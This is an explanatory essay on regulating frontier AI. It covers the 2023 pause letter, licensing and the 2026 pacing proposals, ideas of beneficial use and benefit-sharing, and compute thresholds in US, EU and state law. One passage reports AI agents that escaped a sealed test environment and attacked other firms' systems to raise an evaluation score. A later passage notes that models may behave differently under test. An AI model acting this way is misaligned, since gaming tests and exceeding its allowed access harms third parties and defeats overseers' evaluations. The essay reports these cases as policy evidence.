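# Regulating frontier AI instead of pausing it: the 2023 proposals and the question of who benefits

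## The 2023 call for a pause and the case for regulating instead

The regulation of frontier AI consists of the laws, technical standards and company promises that govern how developers build and release the most capable AI systems. It became a subject in its own right in 2023. That March, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training their most powerful models for at least six months. The laboratories carried on. Over the next nine months, companies, legislators and scholars proposed letting development continue under public rules, chiefly safety standards, outside audits and licences. Most of these proposals dealt with preventing harm. Far less attention went to how anyone would decide whether a given use of AI was beneficial, and who would receive the gains.

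Generative AI, which produces text, images, code or other content on request, was new to most people. Most of it runs on foundation models, which are trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. OpenAI, a San Francisco company, released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022 and the more capable GPT-4 four months later. ChatGPT drew over 100 million users in two months, according to Brookings' mid-2023 commentary *The three challenges of AI regulation*. Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, built OpenAI's technology into its Bing search engine, and Google responded with its own chatbot, Bard. The term "frontier model", which spread in the summer of 2023, means a highly capable foundation model that could have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety, such as skill at designing biological weapons.

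### What the letter asked for

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked all laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause had to be public and verifiable and include every key developer; failing that, governments should impose a moratorium. Laboratories and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols, checked by independent auditors and strict enough to make a system "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Work on existing systems could continue. Fortune (2023) reported more than 1,100 signatories on 29 March, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and the total passed 30,000 by September.

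The letter did not define "more powerful than GPT-4". The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published nine days after the letter's date, suggested using the amount of computation in a training run as a proxy, with the pause applying above some threshold.

Next to the pause stood a list of seven governance measures, which the signatories wanted developers and policymakers to speed up:

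- new regulatory authorities dedicated to AI;
- oversight and tracking of highly capable systems and of large pools of computing power;
- provenance and watermarking systems, to tell real content from synthetic and to trace leaked models;
- an auditing and certification system;
- liability for harm that AI causes;
- public funding for technical safety research;
- institutions with the resources to handle the economic and political disruption.

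The letter closes with the hope that people will engineer AI "for the clear benefit of all". No item on the list assigns anyone to work out what that would mean. Only the last item touches on how AI's economic effects differ between people, and it describes them as a disruption to cope with.

### Pauses, bans, licences and promises

A pause temporarily stops every developer above a set threshold, however careful any one of them may be. A ban has no end date, or ends only when some condition is met. The Future of Life Institute later called for a ban as well, in a letter asking for a prohibition on developing superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public supports it. The AI Safety Newsletter reported that the letter had over 50,000 signatories. Under a licensing system, an activity is unlawful without a public authority's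 permission, but a developer who meets the conditions may go ahead, and the authority can withdraw permission later. A voluntary commitment carries no legal penalty if a company breaks it, though doing so may damage the company's reputation.

Lawyers divide binding rules into ex ante rules, which apply before an activity starts, and ex post rules, which apply after something has gone wrong. *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023), the Future of Life Institute's brief for governments, proposed both kinds. One ex ante proposal would require accredited auditors to certify a high-risk system before its developer could deploy it. One ex post proposal would make developers of general-purpose systems liable for the harm those systems did even without proof of fault (strict liability). A regulator writing an ex ante rule has to know in advance what to look for. A court applying an ex post rule can wait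 for the facts, but by then the harm has happened, and payment cannot adequately compensate for some harms. A pause is the bluntest kind of ex ante rule, because it stops even careful developers.

### What governments and companies did in 2023

The main proposals and acts of that year came in quick succession:

- 29 March: the UK government published a white paper that left AI to existing regulators, guided by common principles.
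- 16 May: Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a US Senate hearing that a new agency should license the most capable AI efforts.
- 25 May: Microsoft published a blueprint for governing AI that also backed licences for highly capable models.
- 6 July: Markus Anderljung and colleagues, in the paper *Frontier AI Regulation*, proposed safety standards for frontier models and ways to enforce them.
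- 13 July: Chinese regulators published interim measures for generative AI services offered to the public, in force from 15 August.
- 21 July: seven US companies made voluntary commitments at the White House on testing, security and the labelling of AI content.
- 8 September: Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley released a framework for a US law with an independent licensing body.
- 30 October: President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which included a duty on developers of the largest models to report to the government.
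- 1 November: 28 countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley declaration on AI risks at a summit in England.
- 8 December: negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states reached a deal on the EU AI Act.

Only the Chinese measures and the executive order had legal force by the end of the year. Support for regulation in general was easier to find than support for a particular rule. Brookings noted that Altman warned, nine days after his Senate testimony, that OpenAI would leave Europe if it could not comply with the EU's planned law. The EU's industry commissioner, Thierry Breton, called this blackmail.

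### The argument by its premises

The case for regulating instead of pausing needs four premises: a pause would forgo benefits, nobody could enforce it, rules can manage the risk, and the rules can be ready in time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, gave versions of the first three. He wrote that stopping or pausing is "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states must not build AI first, because the benefits are great, and because he believes developers can build it safely, but he did not claim that rules can be ready in time.

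One argument against a pause is that if AI saves lives, delaying it means more people die. Amodei had written two months earlier, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and that his own father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Amodei has a commercial interest in this forecast, but the argument doesn't depend on it, since even a more modest benefit would arrive later if developers started later. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, disputed the link between benefits and scale. In *The Pause Letter*, Aguirre (2024) saw no reason to think that better medicine or science required ever larger and more opaque systems, and would have invested in narrow, controllable systems for specific problems. He also pointed out that an accident can do more damage than a delay: after the meltdown at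 Three Mile Island in 1979, the American nuclear power industry all but stopped growing. The argument from delay looks weak against what the letter asked for, because six months without a few giant training runs, with every existing product still on sale, is a small loss by either side's estimate. It is stronger against a longer pause.

Enforcement is the harder problem for the letter. A company that stops alone loses customers to its rivals, and a country that stops alone fears the same on a larger scale. The institute wrote in its FAQs that very few developers could train such models and that six months was too short for anyone else to catch up. It added in its policy brief that governments could detect large training runs, because a model like GPT-4 takes thousands of specialised chips running for months and the supply chain for those chips is highly centralised. These answers suggest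 that a willing government could in principle have enforced a pause, but none tried, and Aguirre conceded a year later that the companies had, if anything, sped up. Licensing faces the same problem, because an agency that licenses large training runs has to detect the unlicensed ones, which takes much the same monitoring of chips and data centres as a pause would. If no state can do that monitoring, licensing fails too, leaving only rules on products that companies choose to sell openly.

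Whether rules can manage the risk depends on whether anyone can tell a safe model from a dangerous one. Amodei argues that the size of the risk depends on choices, such as which safeguards a developer builds, how it tests them, and whether it is willing or obliged to hold a model back. Regulation has good precedents, and Aguirre himself cited the US Federal Aviation Administration, which helped make flying both safe and convenient. But aircraft inspectors know what a safe aircraft looks like, whereas the 2023 letter said that not even the makers of large models could understand, predict or reliably control them. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), reproduces a narrower point made by a Google DeepMind employee in 2026, that developers can test whether an AI behaves well but cannot yet test whether it will keep doing so when it matters.

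According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026 that its AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) had broken out of a sealed test environment, got onto the internet and attacked other firms' systems, including those of Hugging Face and Modal Labs. The agents were trying to raise their score on a cybersecurity evaluation. Most proposals for regulating frontier AI rely on evaluations, which test what a model can do or how it behaves. This one did expose a dangerous tendency, but the episode shows that a regulator cannot take a good score at face value. In a later thezvi post, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz granted that safeguards solve most of the problems of today's systems in practice, but complained that Amodei asserts without argument that this will hold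 for stronger ones.

The last premise, that rules can be ready in time, has held up worst. When the six months ran out, the psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus observed in the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) that no new laws had passed. The European Commission had proposed the AI Act in 2021, but negotiators did not agree on it until the end of 2023. Executive Order 14110 came much faster, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Companies that once favoured light rules came to share the worry that rules would come too late. "Policy—and especially legislation—moves very slowly," Amodei wrote in June 2026, as Axios reported in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Anthropic argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that laws requiring developers to publish their safety practices, which it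 had supported, were no longer enough.

The institute itself wanted a pause because of this slowness. Its policy brief contrasted the speed of AI development with the "slow and deliberate" levers of government and presented the pause as a chance for government to catch up. On that view, pausing and regulating were compatible, and by September 2023 the institute was also asking for registration of large computing resources, audits and deployment licences. The weak point of the proposal was the length of the pause. The institute admitted in its FAQs that the governance measures would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months". A pause long enough to write the rules would have lasted years, and each added year would have increased the lost benefits and made enforcement harder.

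### The question returns in 2026

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of the leading AI companies published the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that their companies might be close to automating much of the work of building new AI systems, and that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing such development. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that the signatories included senior executives, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the text.

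The employees asked for less than the 2023 letter had. thezvi stressed that they called for preparation, not an immediate change of pace, so people who thought a slowdown premature could sign. One tally in his post put the signatories at about 4% of the combined staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and nearly 10% of Anthropic's. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who had signed the 2023 letter, thought the wording understated a danger that would get any bridge closed at once. The employees also acknowledged that the world still lacked the technical and governance tools to set the pace of the whole field, which bears on the enforcement premise. The Future of Life Institute had recommended tracking powerful systems and large pools of computing power three years earlier.

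Axios reported Altman as saying that the Hugging Face breach had forced OpenAI to pause its own model training, and that the industry might have to pace development to give society time to adapt. This suggests that a developer will pause alone when the failure is its own and public. No law required the pause or set terms for resuming training.

Amodei's September essay went further than the employees had. He still thought that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment, the work of making AI systems behave as people intend. He compared it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a fair objection to pausing for research, but the institute also wanted rules, and legislators did not need stronger models to write them. Amodei had changed his mind about slowing down because AI had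 begun to speed up its own development, and because the Hugging Face attack suggested to him that a similar swarm of agents could take over much of the internet within six to twelve months.

He proposed three steps. Companies would first give outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law was an obstacle. The last step would be coordination with authoritarian states, as far as possible. He distinguishes pacing from a pause because training would continue throughout. By November he had turned the plan into an outline for legislation, with required risk assessments, audits and speed limits on AI that improves itself. This made pacing a form of regulation, combining two approaches that people had treated as alternatives in 2023.

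Amodei's motives drew suspicion. The Indian Express noted in *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Amodei wrote that a coordinated slowdown would let leading developers do safety work without losing commercial advantage. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind still agreed with him, but the governments whose help he needed did not. Trump dismissed the calls on 14 September, and the Chinese newspaper *Global Times*, which Alberto quotes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, described the plan as an attempt to hold back China's AI development.

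On 3 September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went beyond pacing and announced a bill to permanently ban companies from developing or deploying superintelligence and to temporarily pause advanced AI development. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, their summary of the bill covered systems that "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities", as well as systems capable of dominating humans, for instance by overthrowing the US government. The first half of that definition is very broad, and much would depend on which human abilities count and who measures them. The 2023 drafters had the same problem with "more powerful than GPT-4". By mid-September Sanders and Casar had not formally introduced the bill, and House Speaker Mike Johnson had said that Congress could not rush AI legislation.

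## What "beneficial use" and "benefit-sharing" mean

People on both sides of the 2023 argument appealed to benefit but meant different things. Amodei meant that certain uses of AI, such as curing a disease, would do good, while the signatories of the open letter hoped that the good would reach everyone. For a regulator who wanted to favour it, a "beneficial use" would have to be one that does enough good to allow or encourage, and people disagree about who should judge that and what they should measure. Benefit-sharing means arrangements that pass gains from AI to people who would not otherwise receive them.

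### Four claims in one word

Someone who calls an AI system beneficial may be making any of four claims:

- a particular use of it does good;
- its release does more good than harm, counting every use;
- the gains reach many people;
- the developer means to do good.

Suppose a company builds a program that finds lung tumours in chest scans earlier than most doctors can, and sells it only to hospitals that can pay a high price. This use of AI benefits a patient whose tumour it finds early, even if the company cares only about revenue. Releasing the program probably does more good than harm overall, unless its false alarms and missed tumours outweigh its early detections. But the gains reach few people, most of whom already had excellent care, and the gap in survival between rich and poor hospitals widens.

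Suppose the makers give the program to every clinic in the world, but trained it only on scans from a few rich hospitals. It may then miss tumours in patients whose bodies or scanners differ from those in the training data, so many individual uses could do harm despite the developer's good intentions and the program's wide reach. A general-purpose model can also do good in one use but harm overall, if it reads scans well in a hospital but helps fraudsters on a much larger scale.

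Each claim needs different evidence. A clinical trial can show whether the scan reader helps patients. Nobody can run a trial of a general-purpose model's whole release. Assessing it would require adding up the model's effects across millions of uses, estimating what would have happened without it, and weighing harms such as fraud against benefits such as cures. Showing that the gains reach many people requires records of who received them. A company can claim good intentions simply by stating them, so a regulator learns least from that claim.

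### Often promised, rarely defined

The vagueness about what counts as a benefit predates the argument over a pause. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, collected 84 sets of AI principles and guidelines from companies, governments and other bodies, and recorded which ethical values each one mentioned. They found beneficence, the duty to do good, in 41 of them and non-maleficence, the duty to do no harm, in 60. Few of the guidelines that mentioned beneficence defined it, and those that did gave quite different meanings, including sharper human senses, human flourishing, peace and happiness, and economic prosperity.

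The guidelines also differed on who should benefit. Companies tended to name their customers, while others named society, humanity, the planet or "all sentient creatures". One document proposed customer demand as proof of doing good, which would make any product that sells well beneficial by definition. The United States and the United Kingdom produced 34 of the 84 documents, and no African or South American country had issued one of its own, so the people writing about benefit to humanity were mostly in rich countries.

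Jobin and colleagues found that benefit was not the only vague word in the guidelines, which rarely defined responsibility and never defined dignity. To prevent harm, the writers proposed many measures, including tests, monitoring, audits and impact assessments, some of them by independent outsiders. For doing good, they offered mostly general aims and a suggestion to develop new measures of human well-being. Jobin and colleagues suspected that this imbalance reflected a general human tendency to give more weight to bad things than to good ones. Another possible reason is that people who disagree about what makes a good life can still agree that injury and discrimination are bad, so rules against harm are easier to write.

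### A definition based on what people can do

London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, tried to supply the missing definition. They started from the premise that only a benefit can justify an AI system's cost or the harms its makers cannot remove. Their model draws on the capability approach of the economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who judge how well off people are by what they are able to do and be.

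In the model, a person has resources *x*, such as money, a home or an AI system they can buy. They have personal characteristics *c*, such as eyesight or the ability to read, and live under social conditions *s*, such as roads, libraries and customs. By choosing a way of using the resources, *f*, the person arrives at a set of activities and states, *b*, which London and Heidari call functionings:

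*b* = *f*(*x*; *s*, *c*)

A book is a resource, and reading is a functioning. Someone who cannot see the print or get to the library cannot turn the resource into the functioning. A person's freedom, *Q*, consists of all the functionings within their reach. Their "real freedom" is the part of *Q* in which they stay above a minimum level on every basic capability. London and Heidari take these capabilities from Nussbaum's list of ten, which includes bodily health, practical reason, play and affiliation (living with and caring about other people).

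People can rank their options in two ways. One ranking, *v*, follows their considered idea of a good life and has a separate entry for each life goal, such as work or family. The other, *u*, follows any other preference, including a passing desire. A person's best available lives, *M*, are the options in *Q* for which no alternative is at least as good on *v* for every goal and better for at least one.

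London and Heidari then distinguish weak from meaningful benefit. A system improves a set of options if the person can replace every old option with one at least as good, and at least one old option with something better. An improvement in *Q*, judged by *u*, is only a weak benefit. Their example is a voice-controlled speaker that lets someone play music without picking up a phone, a small convenience for most users. A meaningful benefit must improve the person's real freedom, judged by the basic capabilities, or their best available lives, judged by *v*. An assistant that helps an older person in early cognitive decline plan meals, keep to a budget and cook could do this by helping them stay independent.

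The model also sets two limits on what a system may do to someone. It must not leave a person who had some way of living above the minimums with none. And if *Q′* is the person's freedom afterwards, then for every *b* in *M* there must be a *b′* in *Q′* such that

*v*(*b′*) ⪰ *v*(*b*)

The system may not take away one of the person's best available lives unless it leaves them another that is at least as good for each of their goals.

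By these definitions, the scan reader benefits the patient whose tumour it finds, since bodily health is a basic capability. A patient whose hospital cannot afford it has the same options as before, and so gains nothing and is not wronged. The formulas determine whether a use is good for one person, but adding up or comparing benefits across people requires a further principle. London and Heidari recommend that assessors give priority to people whom society has historically underserved, but this broad recommendation is not part of the formulas.

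An AI companion, a chatbot that people use for friendship or romance, is a harder case. A man who lives alone and enjoys talking to a companion every evening has gained something he wants, so the benefit is at least weak. It is meaningful if he was below the minimum for affiliation and the companion lifts him above it. But that depends on whether talking to a program counts as affiliation, which someone has to decide before applying the formula.

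Suppose he then sees his friends less and less. London and Heidari assess the options a person has before choosing, and on the first evening the companion takes none away, because he can still phone a friend. The harm builds up through repetition. They note that people develop skills by repeating an activity, as when an adult learns to read, and it seems fair to assume that people can also lose skills they stop using. After a year he may find company difficult, and his friends may have stopped calling. If friendship is one of his life goals, the companion has now taken away one of his best available lives. Pleasant evenings do not make up for that, because *v* keeps the goals separate and a replacement has to be at least as good for each goal.

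The same product can therefore pass on the first day and fail a year later. London and Heidari limit their model to the time of the interaction. They call the choice of time span ethically significant but leave it for later work, although whether the companion counts as beneficial depends on it. They also treat a person's values as fixed. A companion that talks to someone every day might change his values until he sincerely prefers it to his friends, and the model provides no way to decide whether the benefit to him should be judged by his old values or his new ones.

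London and Heidari also limit when anyone may overrule the lonely man. In an example they adapt from earlier work, a man absorbed in conversation steps onto the wrong train and his friend pulls him off. They think this is justified because four conditions hold: the friend knows what the man would choose on reflection, the man is missing a relevant fact, there is no time to tell him, and the remedy is proportionate. A developer that cut the lonely man off after an hour each night would normally fail the third condition, since it could show him how his evenings add up and let him decide. It would probably fail the first as well, because it does not know what he wants from life. Their account favours warnings over bans for competent adults, although they accept that society may prohibit some very dangerous activities if the same conditions hold. For simplicity they consider only adults who can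 make their own decisions, so a companion for teenagers needs a separate argument.

This account separates what people want from what benefits them without letting companies overrule their users at will. It is hard to apply because no regulator can learn the life goals of millions of people. London and Heidari do not intend the model to become software that checks compliance, and it would work better as questions for designers than as a legal test.

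### What there is to share

The gains from a good use can reach other people in more than one way. Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023), in *Democratising AI*, examined what AI companies meant when they promised to "democratise" the technology, and found four meanings. Each can serve as a form of benefit-sharing, with the scan reader as the example:

- Use: people get access to a system, so a rural clinic could run the scan reader.
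- Development: people get the means to build or adapt systems, such as the model itself, computing power or training, so local doctors could adjust the scan reader to their own patients.
- Profits: people get money, so part of the revenue could pay for treatment in poorer hospitals.
- Governance: people get a say in decisions, so patients could influence who receives the scan reader and at what price.

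When companies talk about sharing the benefits of AI, they usually mean letting more people use or develop it. But Seger and colleagues show that people can benefit from a system without having access to it. Few people besides pharmaceutical researchers would gain much from using an AI tool for drug discovery, while anyone who wanted a chemical weapon could use it to search for new toxins. A government could restrict the tool to a few approved users and still make the resulting medicines available to everyone who needs them. Access can also bring very little benefit. A clinic without a scanner gains nothing from free software that reads scans, and finding a tumour does not help a patient who cannot get treatment.

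Sharing the means of development can serve people whom large companies overlook. Seger and colleagues cite BLOOM, a language model that works in 46 languages and that more than 1,000 volunteers built over a year with French government funding. This kind of sharing is the hardest to reverse. Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model (the trained parameters needed to run it) only to approved researchers and some others, but someone leaked them within a week.

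Seger and colleagues note that generative AI draws its value partly from training data that people produced over centuries, so a share of the profits could count as payment for their work. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, said in 2021 that it would be a failure if most of the value went to "a handful of companies in the West Coast of the United States". Possible ways to share profits include taxes, grants and binding promises to donate very large profits.

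Seger and colleagues put governance above the other three. They argued that the value of wider access to AI, or to the money it makes, depends on whether it fits the interests and values of the people it affects, who might reasonably choose restrictions, as they do with some medicines. Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2024), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, likewise argued that democratising AI requires democratic governance, which they thought especially valuable for decisions that affect society as a whole.

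Governance deserves some priority, because somebody has to decide when the other kinds of sharing conflict. But Seger and colleagues say that a democratic process aims at legitimacy, meaning that people accept the decision as fair and well considered, which doesn't show that the decision was right. Voters could fairly approve an AI companion that leaves many of its users lonelier. Citizens of a rich country could fairly vote to keep the gains at home, even though the people abroad who lost out had no vote. Deciding whether a company, a regulator or a panel of citizens should judge benefit therefore doesn't settle what they should measure.

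### Benefit in policy, 2023 and 2026

The White House commitments of July 2023 show how loosely policymakers handled the idea of benefit. The law firm WilmerHale's *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House’s AI Safeguards* (2023) counts eight commitments by seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) names safety, security and trust as the principles behind them, but not benefit. Officials wrote in it that AI offered "enormous promise and great risk" and that America had to protect its society, economy and national security to make the most of the promise. This treats benefit as something that follows once the dangers are under control.

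The companies described their safety work in fairly concrete terms. *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023), by the privacy group EPIC, lists security testing before deployment, sharing information about risk management, and investing in cybersecurity. According to SSTI, an American non-profit that follows science and innovation policy, the testing was to include red teaming, in which people inside and outside the company attack a system to find its weaknesses. An outsider with enough access could check whether this had happened.

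The last commitment was to develop and deploy AI to help address society's greatest challenges. The law firm DWT, in *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023), gave detecting and preventing cancer and combating cyber threats as examples. The companies set no budget, deadline or number of people to reach. A company could have kept this promise by selling an AI scan reader only to rich hospitals. Probably only a company that did no useful research at all would have broken it.

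The safety promises were precise only compared with the benefit promises. The companies agreed to test their models but set no result that a model had to achieve before release. They could easily have made an equally precise benefit promise, such as to publish each year which hospitals and research groups had received their systems and on what terms. DWT thought the commitments provided "some measure of accountability" until binding rules arrived. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) announced a second round of commitments that September.

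*An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) sets out criteria for benefit that a government can fail to meet. Evaluators use it to score a country's AI laws, strategies, guidance and budgets together on 25 criteria in five categories. They score the parts of each criterion from 1, when they find no relevant provision, to 5, when the policy covers the matter in detail and names who is responsible.

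Under the criterion for societal benefit, evaluators check whether the policy identifies areas where AI could do significant good, offers incentives such as grants for work in those areas, and provides for measuring the effects on society. To get a 5 for measurement, a policy must consider negative effects as well as positive ones. Under a separate criterion, social equity, evaluators score whether the policy promotes fair access to the benefits regardless of income or location. A policy that mentions fair access without making it a priority gets a 2. The two criteria correspond roughly to three of the claims that "beneficial" covers: that particular uses do good, that the good outweighs the harm, and that the gains reach many people.

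A government whose only policy on benefit was the promise of July 2023 would earn perhaps a 3 for naming a few areas and a 1 each for incentives and measurement. Under the default weights, societal benefit makes up 4% of the overall score, the same as safety standards, so a country that dropped from 5 to 1 on it would lose only 0.16 points. Prabhakar and colleagues advise readers to start with the results for each category, so that strength in one area does not hide weakness in another.

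Prabhakar and colleagues stress that the scores describe policy on paper, and they had not yet applied the full method to any country. The method also lets each government choose its own measures of benefit. A health ministry that counted the scans its hospitals ran through AI could get a middling mark for measurement without finding out whether more patients survived, or which patients benefited.

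## Which models are covered and what developers must report

Governments must decide which models their rules cover before they can require anything of AI developers, and the 2023 letter left that question open. Lawmakers have since tried basing coverage on training computation, the model's capabilities, the developer's revenue, the number of people a system reaches, and the area in which it is used. These criteria cover different systems. An AI companion that runs on a small model may have millions of users and still fall outside every frontier AI law. Several of those laws may apply to a model that nobody outside the company has ever used.

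### Training compute

A compute threshold is a legal trigger based on the number of operations (additions and multiplications) used to train a model. President Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) required companies to report to the government if they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10²³. Owners of computing clusters also had to report any that could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations a second. At that speed, a cluster would reach 10²⁶ operations in about twelve days and 10²³ in about seventeen minutes, but real training runs take longer because no cluster works at its theoretical maximum.

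The European Union set a lower threshold. Under the AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission can designate models below the threshold as posing a systemic risk.

California again set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations in SB 53, its 2025 frontier AI law. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), developers must count the original training run plus later fine-tuning and other substantial changes, so they cannot stay under the threshold by splitting the work into stages. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the amended text of the state's RAISE Act, uses the same definition.

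SB 53 also lists what officials should consider when they recommend new definitions: whether developers can tell in advance that the law covers them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Compute does well on all three. Developers plan how much compute they will use before training starts, most small firms can quickly tell that the law doesn't cover them, and chip purchases and electricity bills provide evidence of compute use.

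But compute only roughly predicts danger. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposed it as an initial way to find models that might be dangerous, and noted that better data and algorithms also improve performance. A compute threshold can also miss dangerous narrow models. The paper cites a drug-discovery system that produced more than 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons, when researchers asked it for toxic molecules. Such a system is not a foundation model, so the California and New York laws don't cover it, however dangerous it is. Biden's lower threshold for models trained on biological data closed part of this gap, but neither state copied it.

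Developers can also train a small model on the answers of a large one, which is called distillation. In 2023, Stanford researchers spent less than $600 adapting Meta's LLaMA with answers from an OpenAI model, although later research suggested that models trained this way don't match the larger model's abilities. According to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, the version that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 covered distilled models that cost more than $5 million in computing to train. Legislators dropped that clause in the 2026 amendments, which brought the act closer to California's law.

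### Capability, revenue, reach and area of use

A capability trigger covers models that have a dangerous ability, whatever their size. Biden's order partly used this approach, defining its target as a large model that could, for example, make it much easier for non-experts to build a biological weapon. The definition applied even if the developer had added safeguards to block such uses. Until the Commerce Secretary set technical conditions, however, the order used compute to determine who had to report. Anderljung and colleagues deliberately included models that *could* have dangerous abilities, because many safety practices have to start before anyone knows whether a model has those abilities. They admitted that their definition was not precise enough for a regulator to use.

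President Trump chose a capability trigger in the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026). He told agencies to build a classified test of hacking ability and had the director of the National Security Agency decide which models count as "covered frontier models". This could catch a small model that hacks well, which a compute threshold would miss, but not a model that is poor at hacking and good at helping someone make a virus. It also works only once there is a model to test, which is too late to protect the model from theft during training. And a test can miss an ability because the testers did not look hard enough or because the model behaved differently under test.

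California and New York use revenue to decide which developers have the heaviest duties. A "large frontier developer" is one that has trained, or begun to train, a model above the compute threshold and that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The revenue test exempts universities and start-ups from these duties, but it would also exempt an investor-funded laboratory that trained one of the world's most capable models without any revenue. Smaller frontier developers must still publish basic facts about their models and report serious incidents, but in both states the civil penalties for failing to do so apply only to large developers.

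The number of users matters more for harms that build up slowly across many people. In Utah, Representative Doug Fiefia's HB 286 combined a user threshold with compute and revenue thresholds. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), the bill would have required large developers to publish a child protection plan for any chatbot with a million monthly users that minors could foreseeably reach. It died in the state Senate after the White House declared itself "categorically opposed". In the EU, regulators may consider the number of users when they designate a model below the compute threshold. The number of users is a poor guide to the risk of a weapon, since one user is enough to build one, and a developer's internal models have no outside users to count.

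A rule based on area of use covers a system because of the decisions it affects or the people it deals with. It could cover a hospital's scan reader, however little computing power its makers used. Colorado's 2024 AI Act set duties for "high-risk" uses, but in May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement based mainly on giving people notice. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reported EPIC's complaint that the replacement removed many testing requirements. New York regulates AI companions directly. Operators must regularly remind users that they are talking to a bot and make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). These duties address some of the risks to a lonely man who talks to a companion every evening, but his gradual loss of friends would not trigger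 either one. The weakness of this approach is that legislators have to list the uses, and a general-purpose model has uses that nobody has listed.

### Two models, two lines and three years

OpenAI and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, did not publish how much computation they used to train GPT-4 and Grok 4. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimated about 2 × 10²⁵ operations for GPT-4 and about 5 × 10²⁶ for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. GPT-4 is therefore at about twice the European line and a fifth of the American one, while Grok 4 is at about fifty times the European line and five times the American one. A developer releasing a model the size of GPT-4 would have extra duties in Europe but none under the frontier laws of California or New York.

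The lines also lose their meaning over time, because developers find ways to get the same performance from less computation. Epoch AI's researchers estimated in 2024 that the amount needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, close to a threefold gain each year. If a capability needs *C*₀ operations today, then after *t* years it needs

*C*(*t*) = *C*₀ / 3ᵗ

Suppose a dangerous capability needed 10²⁶ operations in 2023, exactly at the American line, and that this requirement fell by two-thirds each year. It would need about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations in 2025, just above the European line, and about 4 × 10²⁴ in 2026, below both lines. The model would be as dangerous as before, but its developer would no longer have to report it to anyone, and many more developers could afford to build it.

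The estimate is uncertain because Epoch AI's range for the halving time was roughly five to fourteen months, which puts the 2026 figure anywhere from 7 × 10²³ to 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations. At the slow end, the model would still be above the European threshold, but the American threshold would be about six times too high after three years. The researchers also measured how well models predict text, and the compute needed for a skill such as hacking may not fall at the same rate.

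### Who may move the line

Someone therefore has to keep the line up to date, and lawmakers have given the job to very different people.

| Rule | Trigger | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | 10²⁶ operations; 10²³ for mainly biological data | The Commerce Secretary |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ operations | The European Commission, unless the Parliament or member states object |
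| Hawley-Blumenthal bill (2025) | 10²⁶ operations | Congress, after the Energy Secretary proposes a change |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations; $500 million revenue for the heaviest duties | The Legislature, with yearly advice from the state technology department |
| New York's RAISE Act | Same as California | The legislature, with yearly advice from the new state AI office |
| Executive Order 14409 | Performance on a classified hacking test | The director of the National Security Agency |

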